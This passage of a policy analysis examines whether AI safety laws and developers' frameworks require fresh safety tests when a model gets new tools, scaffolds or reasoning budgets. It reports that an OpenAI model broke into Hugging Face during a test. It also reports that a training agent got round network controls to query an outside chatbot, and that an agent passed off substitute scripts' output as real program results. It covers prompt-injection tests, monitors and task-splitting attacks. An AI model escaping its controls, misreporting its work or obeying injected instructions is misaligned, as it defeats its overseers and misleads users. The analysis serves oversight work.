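Pistillo and Villalobos list four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand a trained model, or use more inference compute than would normally be economical. The laws address some of this by adding up compute across stages. California counts fine-tuning of an earlier model, and the EU guidelines count the training behind any weights that a developer merges or builds on. But they don't count the compute used to train a larger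 "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one. This approach is harder to apply to inference, which adds no training compute.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders of thresholds reply that a threshold only has to identify the models that need closer scrutiny, and capability tests can then assess those models. Ansari accepts that training compute is useful as a "pre-screen" but says it can't be used to regulate what happens after training. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect proxy for capability but considers it the most suitable criterion for now.

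There is a strong practical case for this first filter because a developer can estimate training compute before it starts a run, so it knows early which duties will apply. When California reviews its law's definitions each year, it must likewise consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A threshold based on inference compute would do badly on all three criteria because the amount used depends on settings that customers choose for each request.

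However, a first filter works only if it passes the dangerous models on to the capability tests. A model trained with 10^24 operations would fall below every threshold, even if it were placed in an excellent scaffold. In the EU, the Commission could still designate it as a systemic risk, but someone would first have to notice what it could do. SB 53 grants no comparable power. In the bill's opening findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and leaves that problem to future legislation. A lower threshold would catch more of these models, but it would also put duties on many developers whose products are harmless.

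A filter also identifies which models to test, but not when to retest them. The EU imposes a continuous duty without a precise list of triggers for retesting. The three states use the phrase "substantially modified" and, for now, let large developers interpret it in their own frameworks. If a framework counts only retraining as a substantial modification, the developer in the opening case could add the browser, the code runner and the tenfold reasoning budget without publishing a new report.

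## Do safety frameworks count changes outside the weights?

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice and the leading developers' own safety frameworks have rules that can apply to updates made without training. The Code lists new tools and extra inference compute as possible reasons to assess a model again. OpenAI's frameworks use more general wording, and the one it wrote to comply with the Code leaves out both examples.

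### Triggers in the EU's Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out what signatories commit to do about systemic risk. Signing is one way for a company to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, though it isn't conclusive proof. When a signatory puts a model on the market, it must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable.

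The Code's commitments apply to models, not AI systems, but its definition of a model is broad and includes different versions of the same model, such as those "with access to different tools". As in the European Commission's guidelines, a model given a browser is still the same model, but under the Code it is a version the signatory may have to assess. Signatories should also consider the software that may foreseeably incorporate the model and the computing power available when it answers.

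A re-evaluation trigger is an event that requires a developer to retest a system. The Code's main trigger applies when a signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety has been "materially undermined". One example is a material change in the model's capabilities through "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". Another is a material change in how AI systems use the model, which could include a new scaffold. Serious incidents and better test methods can also require an update.

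A signatory that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment and the updated report before putting the change on the market. It can reuse any earlier work that still applies. The developer in the opening case would therefore have to decide before release whether the browser, the code runner and the tenfold reasoning budget materially undermined its original safety case. The argument that a browser changes only the product around the model is weak under the Code's definition of model versions.

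Signatories must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models. They can skip it in three cases:

- The model's capabilities, propensities (its behavioural tendencies) and affordances have not changed.
- The company will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk the company has identified.

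Affordances are what a model has available when it runs, and the Code lists tools and computing power among them. The first exception has no materiality test, so on a literal reading, a developer can't use it if it has added even a minor tool since its last report.

### How thoroughly a signatory must test

Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests, which can be fully automated, at trigger points they choose. They must describe and justify these points in their frameworks. A trigger point can depend on training compute or the time since the last test, but also on inference compute, affordances or user access. For example, a developer could run a light test each time it doubled the token limit.

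The lighter tests don't have to meet the Code's standard for elicitation, so they take less work to run, but they may miss the effect of a configuration change. If the developer adds a browser and then repeats the test in a harness without one, the score will stay the same.

The standard for full assessments is much stricter. Samwald and colleagues require state-of-the-art elicitation and mention adjusting inference compute, scaffolding and tools, as well as fine-tuning and prompt engineering. Testers must get at least as much out of the model as the relevant attackers could, and must match the expected conditions of use, including equivalent scaffolds or tools.

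Expected use includes integrations that the developer is planning or considering. It also includes known integrations of similar models, unless the developer can rule out similar use of its own model. A developer that planned to add a browser two months after release should therefore have tested the model with one beforehand. If it did, adding the browser would probably not undermine its safety case.

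Signatories must also keep a safety margin that allows for capability improvements after the assessment and for weak elicitation during it. The Code doesn't specify the margin's size, which is understandable because measured gains vary so much.

The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models frees a signatory from the six-monthly update, outside evaluations and the publication of a report summary. The signatory compares the model with a safe reference model, either one that was on the market before the Code appeared or one that has passed a full assessment. It must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model qualifies for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

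1. The signatory foresees no materially different way for the harm to happen.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference on relevant light benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk.
3. The signatory knows of no difference, including in affordances, that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially.

Because the comparison is between single versions, a model with new tools doesn't qualify for the exemption just because its weights are the same. But the benchmark condition can easily miss gains from configuration changes. For example, a developer that always used the weaker harness on ARC-AGI-3 would have seen none of GPT-6 Astra's gain from the better one. The third condition could still rule out the exemption, but only if the developer foresaw the effect.

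### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on severe risks from biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI systems that improve themselves. It sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and requires stronger safeguards at each. It covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards report doesn't address. Section 3.2 gives four examples:

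- Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally.
- Any agentic system, including significant internal ones, that represents "a substantial increase in the capability frontier".
- A significant change in a model's deployment conditions, such as "significant new features", that makes an existing report no longer reasonably applicable.
- An incremental update or distilled model (one trained on a larger model's outputs) with an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

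The second and third examples can apply to a model whose weights stay fixed. An agent built on an old model could qualify as a new agentic system, and a browser could qualify as a significant new feature. But section 3.2 mentions neither tools nor inference compute, so OpenAI has to decide whether a particular change is large enough to count.

Some thresholds describe a model with tools. The Critical threshold for cyber attacks refers to "a tool-augmented model" that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, that Astra meets this threshold "with the right tools and access". Giving a model a better tool could therefore move it across such a threshold.

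Footnote 6 is more lenient about some changes to the weights. If a model has not reached the High threshold, OpenAI's distilled, fine-tuned or quantized versions of it ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe capability has increased significantly. This is close to a permitted-change class, a kind of update that a developer may make without a new full assessment.

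The exception for significant increases matters because a small fine-tune can have a large effect, as it did with Toolformer. The footnote doesn't apply to models derived from Astra, which is already past the High threshold in cyber.

When OpenAI tests a deployment, it tries to approximate what an attacker could achieve by using the highest-capability system settings, a model version that almost never refuses, and "the best presently-available scaffolds". This should cover most of the configurations customers use on release day. But OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds and elicitation methods keep improving. It monitors new techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed", without a fixed schedule.

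### OpenAI's framework for legal compliance

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's own approach. The new framework serves as OpenAI's safety framework under California's SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU Code requires. It covers only the models that these laws cover, so its scope generally depends on their compute thresholds. A smaller model in a powerful scaffold could come under the Preparedness Framework but would ordinarily fall outside the new one.

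The table compares the two frameworks with the Code.

| | EU Code of Practice | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tools | Named as a possible reason to update the report | Could be a "significant new feature" | Not named, but could count as an integration |
| More inference compute | Named as a possible reason to update the report | Not named, but could change deployment conditions | Not named |
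| Further training | Named as a possible reason to update the report | Covered if the gain is unexpectedly significant | Named as a possible reason to update the report |
| Six-monthly review | Updated report for the most capable models | None | Decision on whether to update the report |
| Lighter tests | Required at trigger points the signatory has justified | Automated tests before every covered deployment | Optional |

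The Frontier Governance Framework gives three examples of reasons to update a report: a material change in capabilities through further post-training, a use or integration in OpenAI's systems that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. The first example closely follows the Code but omits the Code's references to tools and inference compute. OpenAI could treat a new tool as an integration, but the second example covers only integrations that materially increase risk.

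OpenAI's wording on the six-monthly review is also weaker than the Code's. The Code requires an updated report unless an exception applies, while OpenAI commits to deciding whether to update. The Code's first exception requires that capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed at all, but OpenAI's requires only that capabilities "have not materially changed". A developer that had added a browser couldn't use the Code's exception but might still be able to use OpenAI's.

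These omissions don't reduce OpenAI's obligations under the Code. The examples are only illustrations, and the document is a public summary of a framework that signatories must give to the AI Office in full. The public text has more legal force in California, which penalises large developers for breaking their own frameworks and relies on those frameworks for the meaning of "substantially modified".

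OpenAI offers little explanation of that kind. Its rules for updating reports apply to models subject to the EU AI Act, and the framework has no explicit test for a "substantially modified" model. The closest equivalent is its section on light-touch tests, which isn't limited to the EU. OpenAI "may from time to time" run these tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risk profile has changed materially. The text therefore gives little support for a claim that OpenAI broke the framework by adding a browser without a new report.

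### Triggers at other developers

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' policies commonly state when and how often to run tests, and aim for tests that don't underestimate a model's capabilities. Some have used explicit numbers to decide when to test. Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, which combines training compute with improvements in training methods. It also called for one when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

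The six-month rule could catch changes outside the weights because it required a new assessment whether or not anyone had measured a gain. By Davidson and colleagues' estimates, a single enhancement could exceed Anthropic's fourfold step, but effective compute wouldn't have counted a new scaffold. Anthropic replaced this arrangement in version 3.0, in force since February 2026, with a policy built on Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps.

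The first version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set similar intervals, aiming to test models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The September 2025 version requires a further assessment when a later version of a model has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. This wording can cover a new tool, but only if someone notices the improvement.

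Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 addresses changes outside the weights most directly. It calls for initial tests at least every six months to track improvements made after training, including tooling. A model that does well enough on those tests gets a deeper assessment.

### Tool access and OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI's emergency measures in 2026 were tied more directly to tool access than its written frameworks are. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response after one of its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. From 7 August, it also required monitoring whenever Astra ran with tools, even outside training and evaluation.

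OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous rather than on every run with tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company had underestimated what the escaped model could do and so was not monitoring it. A rule that requires monitoring whenever a model has tools still applies when the model's capability is underestimated, but it also covers many harmless runs. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors.

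Another incident followed on 20 September. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes a training run in which an agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, reports that the pause in training and evaluation lasted 11 days.

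The part of the pause that covered inference depended on how a model was configured. As worded, it let a model with fixed weights keep answering in text but not use tools. OpenAI was trying to contain its models after a security failure, so the pause doesn't establish a general rule for product updates. But it does show that tool access can be a workable boundary when a company needs to act quickly.

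OpenAI also matches its protections to a model's access. Its post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides them between research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to IT之家's summary, OpenAI keeps models in training away from the live internet. Once staff use a model internally, it may reach the wider internet and the company's messages, code and infrastructure. This access increases the risk, so OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring.

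As far as is publicly known, OpenAI has not yet turned this practice into a new Preparedness Framework. In August it promised to "evolve" the framework, and the press described the planned change as a rewrite. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, says the company was still working on a framework for its newer safety practices in training. The April 2025 version therefore appears to remain in force.

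### Who decides, and what would show a breach?

All these rules depend on words such as "material", "significant" and "substantial", which the developer interprets first. Under the Preparedness Framework, unclear cases go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group has the final say on whether the framework covers a model. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees the process.

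This arrangement leaves the decision to people who know the product, but outsiders can't easily check what they decide. OpenAI commits to publishing test results for major deployments, but if the group decides that a new tool falls outside the framework, the company may not publish any. Employees can raise concerns and ask for summaries of test results, so a breach would most likely become known through them.

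The EU Code gives a regulator more information. Signatories must keep a detailed description of how AI systems incorporate their models, as far as they know it, and give it to the AI Office on request. They must also record key safety decisions and attach a dated changelog to each updated report. If a developer raised its token limit without updating its report, the AI Office could compare the product's release notes with the changelog, then ask for the internal tests and the reasons for the decision.

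Even with these records, the office would have to show that the developer had reasonable grounds to believe its safety case no longer held. An internal test showing a 20-point gain on hacking tasks would be strong evidence. A developer that ran no test would leave less evidence against itself, which gives developers a reason not to test. But ignorance would not be a complete defence, because AISI's published results give any developer reason to expect gains from larger token budgets on such tasks.

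A breach is easier to prove if the rule refers to a date or a number. Samwald and colleagues require each report to list the foreseeable conditions under which its safety case would fail. If a developer wrote that its case held only up to 10 million tokens per task, the regulator could check a later increase without arguing about the meaning of "material". A missed six-monthly report or trigger-point test would be almost as easy to prove. But developers choose most of the failure conditions themselves, and a developer that writes vague ones will be harder to catch.

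Outside assessors could find evidence that a company would not publish. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The four organisations will get access to some internal resources, such as source code, monitoring systems and unreleased models. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged. The first assessments concern training and internal use, so they are unlikely to examine whether a new feature in a released product should have prompted new tests.

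### The case against frequent mandatory updates

Developers change their products constantly, and most changes don't make a model noticeably more dangerous. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. If a company made one configuration change a week and spent 20 business days evaluating each, it would need 1,040 business days of testing per year, or about four teams working full time. These evaluations would compete for skilled testers with evaluations of new models, which may need the testers more. They could also delay useful changes, including fixes to safeguards.

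If a rule is triggered too often, staff might treat the test as a formality, copying the previous report and changing the date. OpenAI relies more on automated tests for a related reason. It says advances in reasoning let it release better models more often and with less training than before, so its testing methods have to keep pace. It also runs occasional deeper studies to check whether the automated results are reliable.

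None of these frameworks requires a full assessment after every update, though the objection would be strong against one that did. Under the Code, a small change to a product's layout or tone would not normally undermine the safety case. A signatory can reuse earlier results, and a light automated test can show whether a change needs more attention. Testing planned tools before the first release also reduces later work, since the original assessment will cover them.

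The Code also requires signatories to describe how they intend to develop a model over the next six months. This description resembles the list of planned modifications in an FDA change control plan. But the AI Office doesn't approve the plans, and the Code sets no pass marks for them, so a signatory can't use them as advance permission.

Light tests are a good answer to the cost objection if developers run them in the configuration customers will get and compare the results with the last full assessment, not just the previous update. Suppose a developer makes ten changes, each of which adds 3 points on a test of hacking ability, and considers any gain below 5 points immaterial. If it compares each version only with the one before, it will never carry out a full assessment, even though the score rises by 30 points. Comparing each version with the last one it fully assessed would lead to a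 new assessment after the second change, when the gain reaches 6 points.

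## Do agent products get their own safety assessments?

OpenAI added up small gains in this way in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse websites, run programs and act in a user's accounts. As a precaution, it treated the product as High capability in biology and chemistry, and it explained the decision in a system card, a developer's published report on its safety tests of a model or product. Most agent products have no system card of their own. Their developers rely on tests of the underlying model, which is reasonable for some risks but leaves others unexamined.

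### Three OpenAI agents

Operator, the earliest of the three, used a web browser by looking at screenshots and moving a cursor. Deep research searched the web over many steps and wrote a report with citations. ChatGPT agent combined the two. The table draws on OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, *Deep Research System Card* and *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (all 2025).

| Product | Underlying model | Risk rating | Main safeguards added |
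|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (January 2025) | GPT-4o with further training in using a computer | Low in biology and autonomy after new tests; Medium in persuasion and Low in cyber, both carried over from GPT-4o | Confirmations before risky actions, a monitor for hidden instructions |
| Deep research (February 2025) | An early o3 with further training on browsing tasks | Medium in all four categories | Training against hidden instructions, a ban on constructing arbitrary web addresses |
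| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | A new model in the o3 family | High in biology and chemistry, as a precaution | Biology monitors on all traffic, limits on the terminal, memory switched off |

OpenAI changed the weights of all three products' models, so none is purely an upgrade to a fixed model. Operator's extra training taught it reasoning and error correction as well as how to click buttons.

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o model behind Operator with a fine-tuned version of o3 (OpenAI, 2025). It documented the switch in an addendum to o3's system card and kept the layered safeguards it had built for the first version.

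### Why OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent High

ChatGPT agent had a text browser for research, a visual browser for operating websites, a terminal for running code, and connectors to services such as Google Drive. It was the first product OpenAI classified as High for biological risk, according to Fortune (2025). At that level, a model can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat.

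OpenAI ran many of the capability tests on a "helpful-only" version of the agent, trained not to refuse requests. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. On 350 virology questions, it did no better than its predecessors, although all of them beat the human average of 40%. Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with the agent and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They thought it could do days of research in minutes, but it also gave wrong details that could set back a semi-experienced user by months.

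OpenAI also quizzed people with no biosafety background on producing anthrax and the toxin abrin. They averaged 50.5% on abrin with the agent and 44.7% without it, and 36.9% on anthrax with the agent and 37.8% without it. The study could reliably detect only a large effect, so it doesn't rule out moderate help. OpenAI ran the study to test the product's safeguards, and a version of the agent that never refused might have helped more.

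OpenAI found no definitive evidence that the agent had reached the High threshold. But it considered its earlier models already "on the cusp", and the agent was somewhat better. It argued that recent gains might each look minor but could together put a model over the threshold.

OpenAI added new safeguards because of the High rating. A fast classifier picks out biology content and passes it to a reasoning model, which determines whether the user may see the answer. The classifier caught 96% of biology content in OpenAI's tests, and the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard test set. Outside testers then attacked the product. AISI found seven universal attacks, which defeat the safeguards across many requests, and OpenAI patched all seven before release.

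The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and for its outside testing. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critique published the week after the launch, objects that OpenAI didn't address the risk of misalignment, in which the model itself pursues harmful aims. It also notes that OpenAI never stated whether its security controls met the High standard, which the Preparedness Framework requires at this level. The system card describes several controls but doesn't claim that they meet the standard.

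### Separating the training from the tools

To separate the effect of the new weights from that of the new tools, a tester would need to score each set of weights, old and new, with each set of tools. OpenAI published only some of these four scores.

ChatGPT agent's new training and extra tools brought no visible gain over o3 on simple facts. With browsing available to both models, the agent scored 91.4% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and o3 scored 95.4%. On questions about public figures, the agent scored 94.3% and o3 scored 96.6%. OpenAI thinks the agent's more thorough research exposed errors in SimpleQA's answer key, which may explain part of the gap on that test.

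Other comparisons isolate the effect of browsing. OpenAI found that browsing helped somewhat on questions about tacit laboratory knowledge, the kind people usually learn from colleagues or by doing the work. The questions were unpublished, so the models couldn't have looked up the answers. Browsing didn't help on machine-learning interview questions or on PaperBench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published AI research.

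SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the agent performed at about o3's level on tasks that didn't require combining many sources, and better on tasks that did. On ten questions that depended on a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. This suggests that better research accounted for much of the gain. But SecureBio had mostly chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours any system compared with o3.

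The browser can't be the whole explanation either, because OpenAI (2025) had already released o3 with web browsing and Python in April. ChatGPT agent added a wider combination of tools and a model trained as an agent. Without results for o3's weights in the new product, nobody can say how much the tools and the new model each contributed.

The next month, OpenAI took the same precaution with gpt-5-thinking, a general-purpose model. This supports the view that the base model sets the limit, since OpenAI's models were approaching the threshold even without an agent product. The agent's tools and training may have brought the High rating forward by only a few weeks.

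### What a test of the whole product can find

Some risks barely exist until a model has tools. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, hoping the agent will obey them instead of the user. OpenAI tested Operator on 31 such scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. Without safeguards, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Better prompting reduced this to 47%, and the final model was susceptible in 23%.

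OpenAI then added a separate monitor that watches the screen and pauses the agent when it suspects an attack. The monitor caught 76 of 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions, in which testers try to break a system, and wrongly flagged 46 of 13,704 ordinary screens. A test of the model alone would have produced only the 23% figure and missed most of the protection that users had. The monitor's result is probably optimistic, because real attackers can adapt their pages to it.

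A new agent can be safer than its predecessor in one respect and less safe in another. The table compares ChatGPT agent with the o3 version of Operator. Higher scores are better. The tests of hidden instructions were run on the model without its monitors.

| Test | o3 Operator | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores irrelevant instructions on a web page | 89% | 95% |
| Resists leaking data already in the conversation | 80% | 78% |
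| Resists fetching private data and leaking it | 75% | 67% |
| Refuses high-stakes financial tasks | 98% | 89% |

If OpenAI had carried over the o3 Operator results, it would have missed the lower scores. An attack could also have worse consequences, because ChatGPT agent has more tools available at once.

Agents can also do damage without an attacker. OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks and found 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. If a chatbot had drafted the same email, a person could have checked the address before sending it. OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation before such actions, which reduced the risk by about 90%.

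ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have. If each miss were independent, the agent would miss at least one confirmation in 61% of tasks with ten such actions. OpenAI thinks the true confirmation rate is higher than 91%, and the agent asked at least 99.9% of the time for critical actions such as payments.

Longer tasks also reveal behaviour that a single question can't. When SecureBio asked the agent to use a protein-design program, the agent failed to install it, wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the real program's results. The testers also found it easier than with earlier models to combine background research, experimental design and practical help in one request.

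Splitting up a task can defeat a safeguard that judges each request separately. A user might request each harmless-looking piece of a dangerous procedure in a separate conversation, then assemble them. OpenAI considered this risk low because its novices had gained little from the agent. However, the novices had only 60 minutes per quiz, while in OpenAI's own threat model an attacker would need weeks or months. Reviewing a user's whole account is a better defence against splitting. OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its review process, and staff found and banned all the active testers. This shows that the process can catch determined users, but the test did not measure how well it finds attackers hidden among millions of ordinary customers.

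Product tests can also underestimate a model. Operator created a Bitcoin wallet in 10% of attempts, or 30% with better prompts, while GPT-4o had succeeded in 86%. Operator tended to read long strings of characters off the screen instead of copying them, and got some wrong. ChatGPT agent's behaviour apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it. The agent stopped working through long chains of searches and code and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores on two question sets fell below o3's.

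Browsing can distort results in the other direction. OpenAI found that an agent with web access may look up the published solution to a hacking exercise, which raises its score without showing that it can hack. Developers can block sites that contain the answers or write new, unpublished tests. They can also turn browsing off, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT agent's hacking exercises, but then they aren't testing the product as customers use it.

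### How many agents have their own documentation

The best survey evidence comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which covers 30 prominent agents available by the end of 2025: 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 business platforms. The researchers searched public documents and gave developers four weeks to correct the entries.

| Finding | Agents out of 30 |
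|---|---|
| Has an agent-specific system card | 4 |
| Discloses no internal safety results | 25 |
| Has no public information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Has documented third-party testing | 3 |
| Reports scores on capability benchmarks | 9 |

The four agents with their own cards are ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere in the paper, Staufer and colleagues say that only ChatGPT agent and the Google product have a dedicated card, so the count may depend on what qualifies as a card. Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight of the Index's safety categories. It is also closer to a pure configuration change than OpenAI's three agents, because it is a scaffold that runs Anthropic's general-purpose models.

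Developers may have run tests that the low counts miss. A company can test privately, and only four of the 30 developers sent substantive comments. The Index also records information about the agent but not the underlying model. Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose makers publish safety tests, so a business agent with no card of its own may still use a well-tested model.

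But model makers' tests don't cover what other companies build around their models. Perplexity's Comet, a browser agent, can carry out a task with almost no user involvement once it starts. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or third-party testing for it, although security researchers had found several prompt-injection flaws in 2025. Perplexity has published research on defences against prompt injection, but no test results for Comet itself.

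### When a developer can reuse the model's assessment

Repeating every test for every agent would waste effort. ChatGPT agent performed about as well as o3 on hacking exercises and showed no improvement on AI research tasks, so those tests did not affect OpenAI's decision. Many business agents can do far less than ChatGPT agent. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, work mainly with a company's own databases and tools, so a full set of biological tests for each one would add little to the model's assessment. Staufer and colleagues point out that agents' heavy reliance on a few models could let evaluators focus on testing those models well. OpenAI expects that most deployments may need few new safeguards because it can reuse existing ones.

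OpenAI reused part of GPT-4o's safety assessment for Operator. It identified the new capability, operating a browser by sight, and considered which risks this could plausibly affect. It tested biology tasks that needed online tools, such as ordering DNA, and the agent succeeded 1% of the time. It also tested whether the agent could acquire money and computing power, and the agent never completed two of the three main tasks. For persuasion and cybersecurity, OpenAI kept GPT-4o's ratings.

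The decision on cyber is harder to defend. Operator's further training had improved its reasoning and error correction, which could also help with hacking. The Low rating was probably correct, since Operator did badly at code editing and terminal work. But OpenAI inferred the rating from tests of other skills, when a short hacking test would have settled the question.

These cases suggest that a developer can justify reusing the model's result for a given risk if the answer to all four questions is yes.

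1. Are the weights unchanged, or has a short test shown that further training didn't increase the relevant capability?
2. Did the model's testers give it tools and computing budgets at least as powerful as the agent's?
3. Did they cover the kinds of outside content the agent will read and the kinds of action it can take?
4. Do the safeguards behind the original result still work in the agent, including when a user splits up a task?

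If the answer is no for one risk, the developer needs to run a new test for that risk only. Suppose a developer tests a model for biological risk with a browser, a terminal and a large token budget, then connects the same weights to users' calendars with a smaller budget. Calendar access doesn't help anyone make a weapon, so the developer can reuse the biological result as long as the same monitors remain in place. But the developer still has to check whether an attacker can hide instructions in a meeting invitation, and how often the agent deletes the wrong appointment.

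ChatGPT agent fails the first question because OpenAI had trained a new model, and the third because o3's tests didn't cover a logged-in visual browser. The second question has become easier to pass as developers test general-purpose models with tools. Since OpenAI's Critical cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra assumed suitable tools and access, that finding could cover an agent built on Astra with weaker tools, if the agent kept the same protections. Outsiders can check such a claim only if the model's system card lists the tools, token budgets and safeguards the testers used.

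## Should a higher reasoning setting need fresh tests?

An effort setting is a product option that controls how much inference compute a model spends on a request. Raising it increases the token budget but usually doesn't change the weights, tools or safeguards. A developer may therefore be able to reuse an old safety result, depending mainly on how much compute the original testers used.

### What the settings do

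Higher effort settings generally let a model reason for longer before it answers. GPT-6 Astra has several settings, from "none" to "max". OpenAI also sells Pro versions of its models, which work on a request in parallel. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model with a setting that uses parallel computing at run time. Pro, Business and Enterprise subscribers also get GPT-6 Astra Pro, according to OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

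A system can also combine longer reasoning with parallel work. In one set of tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra ran in the Codex coding agent at an effort setting called Ultra, with up to 64 subagents, which are other model instances that take on parts of the task.

Testers can't tell from a setting's name how much computing it uses. At medium effort, Astra's reasoning is much shorter than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the same setting. The highest setting also doesn't always give the highest score. In the better ARC-AGI-3 harness, Astra did slightly worse at max effort than at high. OpenAI avoids this problem by reporting each model's best score at any effort. Some paid options don't add reasoning. Astra's Fast mode, for example, costs twice as much and runs up to twice as fast.

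### How OpenAI has assessed its highest settings

For its Pro products, OpenAI has generally relied on the base model's safety tests. It has added separate tests when it thought the extra computing could affect a risk.

| Product or setting | System card | Tests at that setting |
|---|---|---|
| o3-pro (June 2025) | o3's card | OpenAI referred readers to o3's results |
| GPT-5 Pro (August 2025) | GPT-5's card | Biology tests |
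| GPT-5.4 Pro (March 2026) | The card covered GPT-5.4 Thinking | No public results, according to critics |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026) | GPT-5.5's card | Selected tests, including some in biology |
| GPT-6 Astra at maximum and Ultra effort (September 2026) | Astra's card | Several alignment tests at maximum, expert cyber tests at Ultra |

OpenAI did not give o3-pro its own system card because it used the same underlying model as o3. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at the company, objected that a system card is supposed to cover more than the model. He argued that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment because it expected similar results, it should have said so. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz wanted the charts to include o3-pro's own scores, since they were presumably different from o3's.

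Two months later, OpenAI gave the kind of explanation Brundage had asked for. In GPT-5's system card, OpenAI called the results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for the Pro version and said it had not rerun the safety evaluations with parallel computing. It made an exception for biology because the model was already near the High threshold and parallel computing could raise its scores further.

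The critics raised the complaint again with GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI marketed to people who wanted the best performance on complex tasks. They thought the product was highly unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's misuse filters covered it too, but they wanted published safety results for the strongest product on sale.

OpenAI's approach has a reasonable argument behind it. If tests show that a model is safe even in a scaffold built by an attacker, running it several times in OpenAI's own scaffold shouldn't make it dangerous. The argument holds only if the testers' setup drew out at least as much capability as the new product does.

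The GPT-5.5 results show why that condition matters. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80%, while GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. The test has 60 questions, so Pro beat the baseline by one question. The difference was clearer on a set of biochemistry tests, where GPT-5.5 scored 1.35 points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 8.29 points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking. Switching from GPT-5.5 to the Pro setting added about five times as many points as switching from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5.

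These results didn't change the safeguards. OpenAI had decided in advance that only a 30% jump in the biochemistry score would call for further investigation, and it was already treating GPT-5.5 as High in biology and chemistry. But for a model just below High, relying on the base model's scores alone could have led to the wrong rating.

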